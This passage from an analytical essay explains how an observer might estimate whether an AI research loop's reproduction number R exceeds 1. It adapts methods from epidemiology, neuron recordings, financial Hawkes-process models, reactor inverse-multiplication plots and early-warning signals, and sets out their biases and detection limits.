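The estimate of R is 27/24, or 1.13, but this assumes that every improvement descended from an earlier one. If 6 of the 27 came from staff ideas that did not depend on earlier improvements, R is 21/24, or 0.88. Cori and colleagues similarly assume that every case was infected by an earlier one, and explain that the method can easily allow for imported cases if investigators have identified them. In their data from a 2009 influenza outbreak at a school in Pennsylvania, two late cases, probably infected elsewhere,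 raised the estimate from 0.2 to 0.9.

A wrong generation time can also move the estimate across the threshold. Suppose offspring appear a month later than the observer thought, and the laboratory accepted 16 improvements four months ago. The expected number is then 0.3 × 16 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 24 = 19.6, and R is 21/19.6, or 1.07. The estimate rises because the laboratory was accepting fewer improvements in the earlier months, so each parent must have had more offspring.

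This kind of R describes current conditions. Cori and colleagues compare it to life expectancy, which statisticians calculate from this year's death rates rather than by following this year's newborns until they die. Counting each parent's actual offspring is more like recording how long people actually lived. The two measures can differ a lot when generations are long. In the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo, transmission peaked around day 38, but the people responsible had fallen ill about 23 days earlier.

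Estimates from a single day or month are very noisy, so epidemiologists average over a longer window. For the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore, Cori and colleagues found no clear trend with one-day windows. Four-week windows gave smoother estimates but delayed the point at which estimated R fell below 1. They judged one week a good compromise for this disease, which had a generation time of 2.6 days. By the same ratio, a laboratory with a generation time of six months might need windows of more than a year.

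If the number of cases is growing steadily, its growth rate is enough to calculate R. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that the formula depends on how generation times vary. Let r be the growth rate and T the mean generation time. If all generation times are equal, then:

R = e^(rT)

If they follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, then:

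R = 1 + rT

Equal generation times give the highest R for a given mean. Epidemiologists usually assume a gamma distribution, which falls between these two, and *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the formula for it.

The choice between the two formulas matters little when there is little growth within one generation. For the 1918 influenza pandemic in American cities, with growth of 20 per cent a day and a mean generation time of 2.85 days, the formulas give reproduction numbers of 1.77 and 1.57, while using generation times measured in Japanese households gives 1.73. But for hepatitis C, which takes about 20 years to pass from one person to the next, the formulas give 6.8 and 2.9.

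The next table applies them to a laboratory whose yearly number of improvements doubles every year.

| Assumed mean generation time | R if generation times follow an exponential distribution | R if they are all equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 2 years | 2.39 | 4.00 |

Every number in the table is above 1. If there is no outside input, growth means that R is above 1 and steady output means that R is exactly 1, whatever the generation time. But the laboratories have substantial outside input, and it is growing. Suppose that R is 0.5, the generation time is always six months and the staff's own ideas double every year. Total output then also doubles every year, and the formula gives 1.41. The staff's own ideas account for 65 per cent of improvements. Counting only the other 35 per cent as offspring gives the correct value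 of 0.5.

A log that links each improvement to its parents measures the generation time backward in time, from offspring to parent. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, warn that backward intervals can differ from forward ones. When output is growing, recent parents outnumber old ones, so backward intervals are too short on average. If an improvement has half its offspring after three months and half after nine, the true mean is six months, but in a laboratory whose output doubles every year the mean in the log would be 5.5. The bias is small here but increases with the growth rate. A laboratory's generation time may also be falling as AI agents take over more of the work. An old measurement would then be too long, and the estimate of R too high.

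Incomplete records do not bias the estimate of R if a laboratory logs the same share of its improvements every month, because the missing ones reduce the counts of parents and offspring by the same proportion. A change in that share does bias the estimate. For example, if the share rises from 50 to 60 per cent within one generation because agents log their work more carefully than people, an R of 0.9 would be estimated as 1.08, which is a fifth too high.

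### Why early estimates are too high

*Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak* (Mercer, Glass and Becker, 2011) traces the error to several causes, including which outbreaks researchers choose to study. Outbreaks attract attention when they happen to spread well at the start, so researchers don't estimate R for those that end after two cases.

This effect can be large. Suppose each improvement leads to either two more or none, with equal probability, so R is 1. An observer starts from one improvement, counts offspring over two generations, and divides by the number of parents. Half of the time, the first improvement has no offspring and the estimate is 0. Otherwise there are three parents with a total of two, four or six offspring, so the estimate is 0.67, 1.33 or 2. Among families still alive after the second generation, the average estimate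 is 1.56.

Rebuli, Bean and Ross (2018), in *Estimating the basic reproductive number during the early stages*, measured the bias in more realistic conditions. They simulated influenza-like outbreaks with a true R of 1.2 or 1.4 and, for each value, kept 1,000 outbreaks that passed 50 infections within two weeks. A method that ignored this selection gave estimates about 0.3 higher on average than one that allowed for it. An error of that size would make a loop with a true R of 0.9 appear to have an R of 1.2.

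They then applied both methods to the 2009 influenza outbreak in Western Australia. The corrected estimates stayed between 1 and 1.1. The difference between the methods was largest in the first few weeks, then faded gradually. Even the corrected estimates were probably too high, because the model did not account for imported cases, and 53 per cent of the first 102 cases came from the state of Victoria or were directly related to cases from there.

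Early records often also lack the first generations. If the first few cases go unnoticed, later cases seem to have come from fewer parents than they did. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* (Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti, 2022) corrects for this by assuming that the unseen cases grew exponentially and filling them in. A laboratory that began its log when it introduced coding agents would have the same gap, since many of the first logged improvements would have parents that predate the log.

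The remaining cause Mercer and colleagues identify is that outbreaks often begin in groups where the disease spreads unusually easily. AI research assistance also began where conditions were best, in coding tasks with quick automatic tests. An R measured on those tasks would probably overstate the R for a laboratory's research as a whole. Outsiders mostly hear about the research programmes that succeeded, so the selection effect applies fully to their estimates.

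### Why a rise through 1 is harder to detect than a fall

All these estimates treat R as roughly constant, but an observer of a research loop wants to know when R passes 1. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (2022) studied how quickly anyone could detect such a change with perfect case reports. Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases and compared an estimate that used only the cases so far with one that used the whole record. When R rose through 1, the real-time estimate lagged behind the other by about the average generation time, which was 5 to 10 times longer than the lag when R fell through 1.

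A rise in R through 1 is harder to detect than a fall because the standard error, √(R/N), is larger when there are fewer parents (N). R usually falls through 1 when an epidemic is large and governments have begun to act, so there are many parents. It rises through 1 after a quiet period, when there are few. With 400 parents, the standard error at R = 1 is 0.05, but with 25 it is 0.2, which would hide a rise to 1.2. Parag and Donnelly conclude that collecting other kinds of data would help more than better statistics, and that it may be worth responding early to a suspected rise and accepting some false alarms.

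A research laboratory has an advantage over a public health agency because its staff keep supplying improvements even when R is low, so there may be many parents just before R crosses 1. If R rose for all of them at once, the observer would probably not face the same long delay.

A rise that begins in one part of the laboratory would be harder to see. Suppose AI agents working on training code produce 10 per cent of the improvements and have an R of 1.5, everything else has an R of 0.8, and neither part contributes to the other. The average over all parents is 0.87. Without outside input, the agents' share would grow each generation, and the average would rise to 0.92, 1.00 and then 1.10. The loop as a whole is supercritical from the start because the largest eigenvalue of its reproduction matrix is 1.5, but the average doesn't clearly exceed 1 until the fourth generation. The average would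 take longer to exceed 1 if staff kept supplying ideas to the other part.

Parag and Donnelly show that mixing groups in this way always makes a local rise harder to detect. Separate estimates for each team would help, though each would be based on fewer parents. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* proposes an alternative statistic and tests it on six COVID-19 datasets in which a resurgence started locally and then spread.

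### Deciding which improvement caused which

An improvement often has several parents, whereas contact tracers can assume that every infected person caught the disease from one source. In the imaginary log, the estimate of 0.83 came from splitting credit between parents, such as B and C for F, even though the laboratory would have lost F if it had lacked either one. Giving full credit to both parents of F, and to both parents of I, raises the count from 5 to 7 and the estimate to 1.17.

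In a Galton–Watson process, each individual has only one parent, so the theory doesn't determine which count is right. Giving full credit is closer to Burtsev's definition of R, which depends on what a small extra lead would add. By the same reasoning, if either of two earlier improvements would have been enough for a third, neither should get credit for it.

Choosing between two possible parents in the log affects R much less than deciding whether an improvement had any parent there at all. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith divided the ambiguous monkeypox clusters in two quite different ways and got the same R, because the number of people infected by other people didn't change. Distinguishing those people from the ones infected by animals was the difficult part. Even a trained team in the field might be unable to tell whether a mother caught monkeypox from her sick child or from the infected meat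 that made the child sick.

Research has many such common sources. A new cluster of chips may make two improvements possible, and the later one will look like the offspring of the earlier one. If an observer wrongly credited staff ideas E and H in the imaginary log to earlier improvements, the estimate would again rise from 0.83 to 1.17.

Software records show what an improvement was built on, but not whether it would have happened anyway. In a loop like autoresearch, each accepted change is an edit to the previous best script. The version history therefore gives every change except the last exactly one offspring, so an observer who relied on it would find an R of about 1 in any such loop.

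A longer log doesn't correct mistakes in tracing improvements to earlier ones. In a laboratory with steady output, R is the share of improvements that depended on earlier ones, so misjudging one improvement in ten moves the estimate by 0.1. By comparison, the standard error at R = 0.9 is only 0.03 with 1,000 parents and Poisson offspring.

A laboratory could measure the dependence experimentally by withholding some improvements from one group of researchers and comparing its later output with that of a similar group. Suppose each group normally makes about 50 improvements per generation. Withholding one improvement would reduce the first group's output in the next generation by about R improvements, but chance alone would give the difference between the two groups' counts a standard deviation of 10. Withholding 20 at once would give an estimate of R with a standard error of 0.5. To distinguish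 an R of 0.9 from one of 1.1 with the same error rates as before, the laboratory would need about 40 such comparisons, each requiring a group to work for a whole generation without 20 improvements the laboratory already had.

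## Estimating it from activity alone, when ancestry is hidden

Few observers have a log of which improvement led to which. An outsider may have only a count, such as the number of improvements a laboratory adopts each month, and the laboratory itself may have only a count for the years before it began keeping a log. An observer can still estimate R from the count, because a chance burst of activity takes longer to fade when improvements lead to others.

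Suppose that each improvement leads to an average of R others in the following month, and that the staff add h ideas of their own. If A is the month's count, then:

Expected A next month = R × A this month + h

This is a branching process with outside input. If R is below 1 and h is constant, the count fluctuates around an average of h/(1 − R). A laboratory with R = 0.8 and h = 10 averages 50 improvements a month, as does one with R = 0 and h = 50. They differ only in how the monthly count fluctuates. After a month with 60 improvements, the first laboratory can expect 0.8 × 60 + 10 = 58 the next month, while the second can expect 50. After a month with 40, the first can expect 42 and the second 50.

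Fitting a straight line to a plot of each month's count against the previous month's therefore gives a slope of R and an intercept of h. Unlike the Harris estimator, which works only if someone has already separated staff ideas from descendants, the regression separates them using only the monthly counts, as long as the staff's contribution doesn't drift.

This method needs a long record. In a short series, the estimated slope tends to be too low because the observer has to estimate the mean from the same few points. With R = 0.8 and 24 months of data, the estimated slope would average about 0.66, with a standard error of roughly 0.12.

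The observer also has to know the generation time. If the monthly slope is 0.9, a disturbance fades at about 0.105 per month. If generation times also follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months, Wallinga and Lipsitch's formula, R = 1 + rT, gives R = 1 − 0.105 × 6 = 0.37. When the slope is exactly 1, R is 1 whatever the generation time.

### Seeing only part of the activity

Recording a constant share of improvements doesn't bias a ratio of offspring to parents, but it does bias the slope of this regression toward zero. Which improvements get recorded is random, and this adds variation to each month's count that is unrelated to the following month's.

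Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, worked out by how much. If α is the share of activity in the record, the slope is R × b, where:

b = α² × (variance of the full count) / (variance of the recorded count)

In a simulated network with R = 0.9, recording 10 per cent of the units gave a slope of 0.31, and recording 1 per cent gave 0.05. At 1 per cent, an observer would mistake a loop close to the threshold for one with almost no feedback, and a longer record would only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

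Their remedy, multistep regression, also compares each month with the months two, three and more steps later. In a full record, the slope at a lag of k months is R^k, because the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor of R every month. In a partial record, all of these slopes shrink by the same factor b:

Slope at lag k = b × R^k

The observer can then estimate R from how quickly the slopes fall, without knowing what share of the activity is missing. The table gives the expected slopes for R = 0.9 when offspring and outside input both follow Poisson distributions.

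| Share of activity recorded | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 50 per cent | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 per cent | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 1 per cent | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

The slopes in every row fall by 10% at each step, which gives the correct R of 0.9. But in a record of 100 months, each slope in the last row would have a standard error of about 0.1, more than twice the largest number in that row. Wilting and Priesemann ran their simulations for 10 million steps by default. They warn that in short and very incomplete records, independent activity can look much like near-critical activity, because the slopes hardly change with the lag in either case.

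Neuroscience has long records, but electrodes pick up only a few dozen of the many neurons in a brain area. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons in the cortex fire almost independently (R near 0) or at the threshold (R = 1). For 50 neurons in a cat's visual cortex, ordinary regression estimated R at 0.27 and multistep regression at 0.98. For single neurons, the median estimates were 0.06 and 0.95, respectively. Across recordings from rats, cats and monkeys, the multistep estimates ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.984. At that median, one spike from outside eventually leads to about 60 spikes, counting itself, before the activity dies out. This doesn't fit either view well, although ordinary regression would have seemed to support the view that neurons fire almost independently.

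Wilting and Priesemann also tested the method on measles in Germany, where they expected case reports to be nearly complete. Ordinary and multistep regression both gave about 0.88. When they deleted cases at random, the ordinary estimate fell and the multistep estimate stayed the same. They estimated 0.98 for norovirus and 0 for serious infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium that was spreading very little in Germany at the time.

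They then used yearly measles reports from the World Health Organization and found values between 0 and 0.93, which tended to be lower in countries with more vaccination. Measles passes from one person to the next in about two weeks, so each yearly step covers about 25 generations. The estimates may be useful for ranking countries, but they are not literal reproduction numbers.

The proof that multistep regression works assumes a subcritical process with steady outside input. If the input changes slowly, neighbouring months have similar counts even without feedback, and the estimate is usually too high. Suppose a laboratory has no feedback, but the number of ideas its staff contribute doubles every year. Each month's count is then about 6 per cent higher than the last, so the regression gives a slope of about 1.06, which wrongly suggests that the loop is above the threshold.

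Wilting and Priesemann check for this problem by testing whether another curve, such as a straight line or an exponential that levels off above zero, fits the slopes much better than b × R^k. Only 124 of the 194 countries' measles records passed their tests. A laboratory with a few dozen monthly counts would have trouble even running these tests, because its slopes would be too noisy to distinguish one curve from another.

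### Market trades and a changing background

Two groups of researchers have argued for years about how far a changing outside input can distort R, using data on financial markets. They wanted to know how many price changes are reactions to earlier price changes rather than to news. Both used a Hawkes process, a branching process in continuous time in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

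Rate at time t = μ + the sum of φ(t − s) over all earlier events, where s is the time of each event

The background rate μ is the outside input. The memory curve φ describes how an event's influence fades, and the area under it is R. When μ is constant and R is below 1, R is again the share of events that earlier events triggered.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied this model to 24 million price changes in a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They assumed that memory fades exponentially and fitted the model separately to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, short enough for μ to be roughly constant. R was about 0.3 between 1998 and early 2000, reached 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attributed the rise to automated trading.

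They also examined two sudden price falls in 2010. During the "flash crash" of 6 May, which spread through automated trading, R rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. It had left its normal range about 15 minutes before the peak. On 27 April, when prices fell after a downgrade of Greek debt, R hardly changed. The theory predicts this contrast, but we can't estimate a false alarm rate from two events chosen afterwards.

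Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that R stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They used two-month periods and a power-law memory curve, in which an event can still trigger others days later. A 30-minute window misses those late effects.

To test this explanation, they simulated markets in which R was always 1 but traders reacted faster every year. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these simulations, the estimated R was well below 1 and rose steadily, much as it had for the real market. If this explanation is right, feedback in the real market had become faster but not stronger.

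In reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) reports simulations in which the fitted R was far higher than the known true R.

| Feature of the simulated data | True R | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events, with daily rates copied from the real market | 0 | about 1 |
| Background rate differs by 40 per cent between two halves | 0.5 | 0.9 |
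| Background rate differs by 60 per cent between two halves | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 per cent of the gaps between events are twice the longest normal gap | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Slightly wrong shape for the long-tailed memory curve | 0.8 | about 1 |
| Independent events recorded in one-second batches but treated as accurate to a millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |

The first row is the most damaging because it reproduces the disputed result with no feedback. In the model, the only possible reason for some days being busier than others is that events trigger more events. Standard checks of fit didn't reveal the error. Long-tailed memory curves were also very sensitive to unusually long gaps, because almost any gap can be fitted as a delayed reaction. The exponential curve was barely affected.

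The two sides also disagreed about which fit to believe. For March and April 2001, Filimonov and Sornette found that the model fitted best with R at 0.08. A second solution, with R at 1.11, fitted less well but was close to the published estimate. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, replied that the better fit mostly described clusters within a millisecond, which came from the way the exchange bundled its messages. They thought the second solution described the actual trading better.

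They also offered a much simpler estimate that requires no memory curve. The observer counts events in windows of equal length and calculates:

R ≈ 1 − √(mean of the counts / variance of the counts)

Counts of independent events have equal mean and variance, so the estimate of R is 0. Feedback makes the counts more variable, which raises the estimate. Hardiman and Bouchaud used short windows of fixed length and reproduced the rise that Filimonov and Sornette had found. As they lengthened the windows, their estimate for 2010 approached 1.

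But this formula also counts any change in outside input as feedback. For example, the staff of a laboratory with no feedback might produce an average of 80 improvements a month in half of the months and 120 in the other half. The overall mean is 100. The variance is 100 from chance plus 400 from the changing average, so the formula gives 1 − √(100/500), or 0.55. If the laboratory were ten times as large, with averages of 800 and 1,200, the formula would give 0.84. The error grows with larger counts because random noise becomes smaller relative to the change in input.

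Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge that slow variation in trading is counted as feedback when the window is long. They say their conclusion holds only if a Hawkes process describes markets exactly, and they find it very plausible that markets are more complicated.

Later studies let the background rate vary and used statistical criteria to choose how flexible it should be. With this method, *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejected an R of 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that R was usually well below 1 and depended little on the length of the window. Assuming a constant background made little difference over periods of up to two hours, but raised the estimate of R by as much as 0.3 over several days.

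In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, Bouchaud (2024) still considers near-critical markets a plausible explanation for large price swings without news, though he accepts that the analogy with physics may be misleading.

The evidence for a changing background seems stronger, since it can produce the whole effect. But a flexible background can cause the opposite error. If the observer lets μ follow every rise and fall in activity, the model attributes nearly everything to outside input and R comes out close to 0. An AI laboratory could make the same error by removing the trend from its monthly counts, because some of that trend may be the feedback it is trying to measure. In *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, Wehrli and Sornette (2022) describe the same difficulty in separating earthquakes from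 aftershocks and in telling whether a video spreads by itself or because of publicity.

### How reactor operators approach the threshold

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Operators can't trace a neutron's ancestry either, but they routinely measure how close R is to 1. During start-up, they usually do this with an inverse-multiplication plot. A historical review by Idaho National Laboratory found the method in use across all the reactor designs it assessed, regardless of type, period or country.

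The operators begin with a neutron source in a subcritical reactor. Without it, the instruments might detect too few neutrons to follow the start-up, as DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, explains. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the population settles at:

N = S/(1 − R)

This is the average h/(1 − R) from the start of this section. The operators withdraw the control rods, which absorb neutrons, a little at a time. After each step, they wait for the count to settle and divide the original count by the new one. This ratio shrinks in proportion to 1 − R and reaches zero at the threshold. The operators don't need to know how strong the source is, only that it hasn't changed.

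DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), from the same handbook, gives the counts and ratios in the first three columns below. The last column shows where a straight line through the two latest ratios reaches zero.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | Original count / new count | Predicted threshold (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.91 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 | 13.2 |
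| 6 | 86 | 0.58 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 | 13.2 |

The first prediction places the threshold dangerously far out. An operator who trusted it and withdrew the rods 15 inches would have passed the actual threshold. From the third reading onwards, the predictions agree to within about a quarter of an inch, long before the reactor reaches the threshold. At 12 inches, 1 − R is a tenth of its starting value, so if R began at 0.9, it is now 0.99.

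Operators have to wait longer after each step as R rises. The population needs about 28 generations to cover 95 per cent of the distance to its new level when R is 0.9, and about 300 when R is 0.99. If operators read the count too early, it will be too low and the threshold will seem further away than it is. Twenty-eight generations take about three seconds when the average generation time is a tenth of a second, but would take 14 years in a laboratory where it is six months.

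Physicists can also estimate R from the random fluctuations in neutron counts while the reactor stays in one state. In the Rossi-alpha method, named after the physicist Bruno Rossi, they record when each neutron reaches a detector and count how many others follow after each length of delay. Unrelated neutrons arrive at a constant average rate. Neutrons from the same chain add an excess that fades as e^(−αt), where α here is a rate of decay:

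α = (1 − R)/ℓ

ℓ is the average lifetime of a neutron, and R leaves out the small share of neutrons that atoms release only after a delay. If ℓ is a ten-thousandth of a second and α is 500 per second, R is 0.95. Detectors catch only a few of the neutrons, which makes the excess smaller but doesn't change how fast it fades. Multistep regression relies on the same fact.

The Feynman-alpha method, named after Richard Feynman, uses the variance of the counts divided by their mean. The ratio is 1 for unrelated neutrons and higher when some of them belong to the same chains. The excess above 1 increases with the length of the counting window, T, in proportion to:

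1 − (1 − e^(−αT))/(αT)

Physicists find α by fitting this curve to counts from windows of many lengths. The method resembles Hardiman and Bouchaud's simple formula, but a reactor's source is steady, so a higher variance comes from the chains.

Reactor operators can also withdraw a rod by a set distance, put it back and repeat the measurement. They know from physics how long neutrons live and roughly how R responds to the rods. Even so, they approach criticality with great care. *Approach to Critical* (Groh, 2004), a training course for Canadian operators, describes start-up as a reactor's most vulnerable state.

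An AI laboratory can't return to the state it was in before a discovery, and a new model often arrives together with more staff and chips. Nobody has a law that predicts how R changes from one model to the next. Suppose a laboratory's pace with four successive models is 100, 125, 167 and 250. Dividing the first pace by each of the four gives 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and a straight line through these values reaches zero two models later. The plot would look the same if R was zero throughout and the outside input grew by 25, 33 and 50 per cent between models. The leading laboratories' staff and chips have recently been growing faster than those rates.

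## Slow recovery as a sign that the threshold is near

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a threshold, an effect known as critical slowing down. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the neutron count takes longer to settle each time operators bring the reactor closer to its threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists use this slowing as a warning because they can look for it without knowing where the threshold is. An observer of an AI research loop could look for the same slowing.

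A one-line model shows why it happens. Let y be a system's distance from its usual state:

next y = ρ × current y + noise

If ρ is 0.5, half of any deviation is left after one step. If the force pulling the system back weakens, ρ rises towards 1 and deviations last longer. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the variance of y, which equals the variance of the noise divided by 1 − ρ², rises too. ρ is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next.

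| ρ | Steps until 37 per cent of a deviation is left | Variance, if the noise has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 10.3 |

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance as early warnings. In the models it reviews, slowing typically starts far from the threshold, so there could be time to act. Variance is the least specific of the three, because it also rises when the shocks get larger. A laboratory that began hiring in big batches would have more variable progress even if ρ stayed the same.

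### The standard procedure

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes how to test a record for these signs. It demonstrates the procedure on a simulated population that collapsed after about 970 time steps under slowly increasing harvesting.

They first removed the trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the record, because a trend makes neighbouring values similar even in a system that recovers quickly. They then calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation inside a window half as long as the record, moving the window forward one step at a time until it reached the end.

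Dakos and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure whether an indicator rose. It compares every pair of values and subtracts the share of pairs that fall over time from the share that rise, so it is 1 for an indicator that always rises and about 0 for one with no trend. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so an indicator can drift upwards for a long time by chance. They therefore simulated 1,000 records with the same short-term correlations as the real one but no approaching threshold, and checked how often the indicator had an equally strong trend in these.

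The rise in autocorrelation had a tau of 0.94, which chance would produce at most once in 1,000 records. The rise in standard deviation was weaker, and chance would produce one as strong in about 7 per cent of records. The simulation was a favourable case because it had a known threshold and 970 evenly spaced observations. A laboratory that measured its progress every month would need about 80 years to collect as many.

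The result also depends on the smoothing. If the smoothed curve follows the record too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that the test is meant to detect, and in some of these trials the standard deviation then appeared to fall. If the curve is too stiff, part of the trend remains and looks like slow recovery. Stiff curves are especially risky when the trend bends sharply, as it would in an accelerating research loop.

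### Recovery times in a research loop

In a research loop, the deviation is a laboratory's small lead over its expected path, as in Burtsev's model. Without a delay, the lead fades at a rate of vσ × (1 − R), where v is the laboratory's pace and σ is hardening. The time until only 37 per cent of it is left is therefore:

Recovery time = 1/(vσ × (1 − R))

The next table uses the same assumed value of vσ, 1 per year. The last column adds a half-year delay before each gain improves research. Near the threshold, a delay of τ makes recovery about 1 + vσRτ times as long.

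| R | Recovery time without delay | Recovery time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 14.6 years |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 29.6 years |

The slowing is large, but the recovery times are also long. Dakos and colleagues warn that the indicators work only if conditions change more slowly than the system responds. If R rises by 0.1 a year, it goes from 0.8 to 1 in two years, but a disturbance at the start of that period already takes five years to fade. The loop would cross the threshold long before its fluctuations had adjusted to the new conditions.

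Recovery time also depends on the laboratory's pace. If the pace doubles while R rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the recovery time stays at 2.5 years and the observer sees no slowing. METR's estimate of a recent doubling at Anthropic suggests that this is a realistic problem. Conversely, a laboratory that lost half its chips might recover half as fast with R unchanged, and the observer could wrongly conclude that R had risen. The observer could correct for pace by measuring how much further progress a laboratory makes while a lead fades, instead of how many years pass, but that requires a good measure of progress.

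### Why this is another way of estimating R

The one-line model is the same as the regression from the previous section, in which the expected next count is R times the current count plus the outside input, h. Counting in generations instead of months and subtracting the long-run average, h/(1 − R), from both sides gives:

Expected deviation in the next generation = R × current deviation

So ρ over one generation is R, and the recovery time is −1/ln R generations, as Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues show in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* (2020). At R = 0.98, recovery takes 49.5 generations. Their software obtained this figure from simulated data containing only 5 per cent of events, but the data covered ten runs of 20,000 steps each.

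The autocorrelation from one generation to the next equals R exactly only if generations are separate. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) uses a model in which people catch a disease, pass it on and recover at random moments, so generations overlap. The autocorrelation over one average generation is then e^(−(1−R)), which is 0.61 at R = 0.5 and 0.951 at R = 0.95. The difference between the autocorrelation and R disappears as R approaches 1.

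A high R from the regression and a high autocorrelation therefore count as a single piece of evidence. The same sources of error, such as slowly changing outside input, also affect both.

Better record-keeping can also produce a false warning, because the lag-1 autocorrelation rises with the share of improvements recorded, by Wilting and Priesemann's formula for partial records. In the earlier example with R = 0.9, it was 0.33 when the log contained 10 per cent of improvements and 0.76 when it contained half, so a laboratory that gradually improved its log would seem to be approaching the threshold. Brett and colleagues therefore can't be right in general when they suggest that better reporting raises the number of recorded cases without raising the autocorrelation, which would make better reporting easy to tell apart from a real approach to the threshold.

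In the model Brett and colleagues used, the average and standard deviation of the number of cases are both proportional to 1/(1 − R). Analysts often divide the standard deviation by the average to compare series of different sizes, but here that ratio stays constant all the way to the threshold. The variance divided by the average is more useful because it equals 1/(1 − R), which rises from 2 at R = 0.5 to 10 at R = 0.9.

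An observer looking for a trend doesn't have to know the generation time. As long as that time stays constant, a rising autocorrelation means that R is rising. But the trend alone doesn't show how close R is to 1.

### What a short record can show

The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is approximately √((1 − ρ²)/n), where n is the number of observations. With 50 observations and a true value of 0.9, this is 0.06. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give the usual approximation for the downward bias in short records:

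Bias = −(1 + 3ρ)/n

For the same record, the bias is −0.07, so an observer would typically find a value of about 0.83.

Suppose an observer has one observation per generation for 50 generations and wants to know whether R is 0.8 or 0.95. Because the estimate is biased downward, it would average 0.73 if R is 0.8 and 0.87 if R is 0.95. To keep the false alarm rate at 5 per cent, the observer would have to set the alarm at about 0.87, which would detect an R of 0.95 only about half the time. Collecting the data would take 25 years if a generation takes six months.

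Sørbye and colleagues' simulation-based correction removes nearly all of the bias but makes the estimates more variable. With 15 observations, the typical error rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29. The bias matters less for a trend test because it is similar in every window of the same length and mostly cancels out. But each window is only half as long as the record, so 50 observations leave 25 in each window, and the standard error at ρ = 0.9 grows to 0.09.

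Measuring more often barely improves the estimate of the recovery rate. If a disturbance takes five years to fade, a ten-year record covers only two recovery times, whether it contains 120 monthly measurements or 3,650 daily ones. The standard error of the estimated rate is roughly √(2 × rate/length of record). When vσ is 1 per year and R = 0.8, the rate is 0.2 per year, and after ten years the standard error is also 0.2. Distinguishing R = 0.8 from R = 0.95 with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power would then take about 75 years. A laboratory where research moved ten times as fast would still need seven or eight years, during which R would have to stay constant.

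### Sudden collapses and smooth crossings

Ecologists developed these indicators mainly for sudden collapses. A fish population, for instance, may shrink only slightly as fishing increases, then crash when fishing passes a critical level. The crash is self-reinforcing, and a small reduction in fishing doesn't bring the fish back. A warning is valuable here because the population's average size gives little indication that a crash is near.

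When R passes through 1 in a research loop, a lead that used to fade slowly begins to grow slowly. The loop has no second state to fall into. Scheffer and colleagues say the indicators tend to appear before smooth thresholds like this too, but in practice they may be too weak to detect.

O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, tested this with simulated epidemics in which R changed slowly and a few infected people kept arriving from outside. They ran 500 simulations of each case, and 500 more in which conditions stayed constant. They scored how well the trend in each indicator separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

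Most indicators scored close to 1 when vaccination lowered R past 1, but barely above 0.5 when R rose past 1, which is the direction that matters for a research loop.

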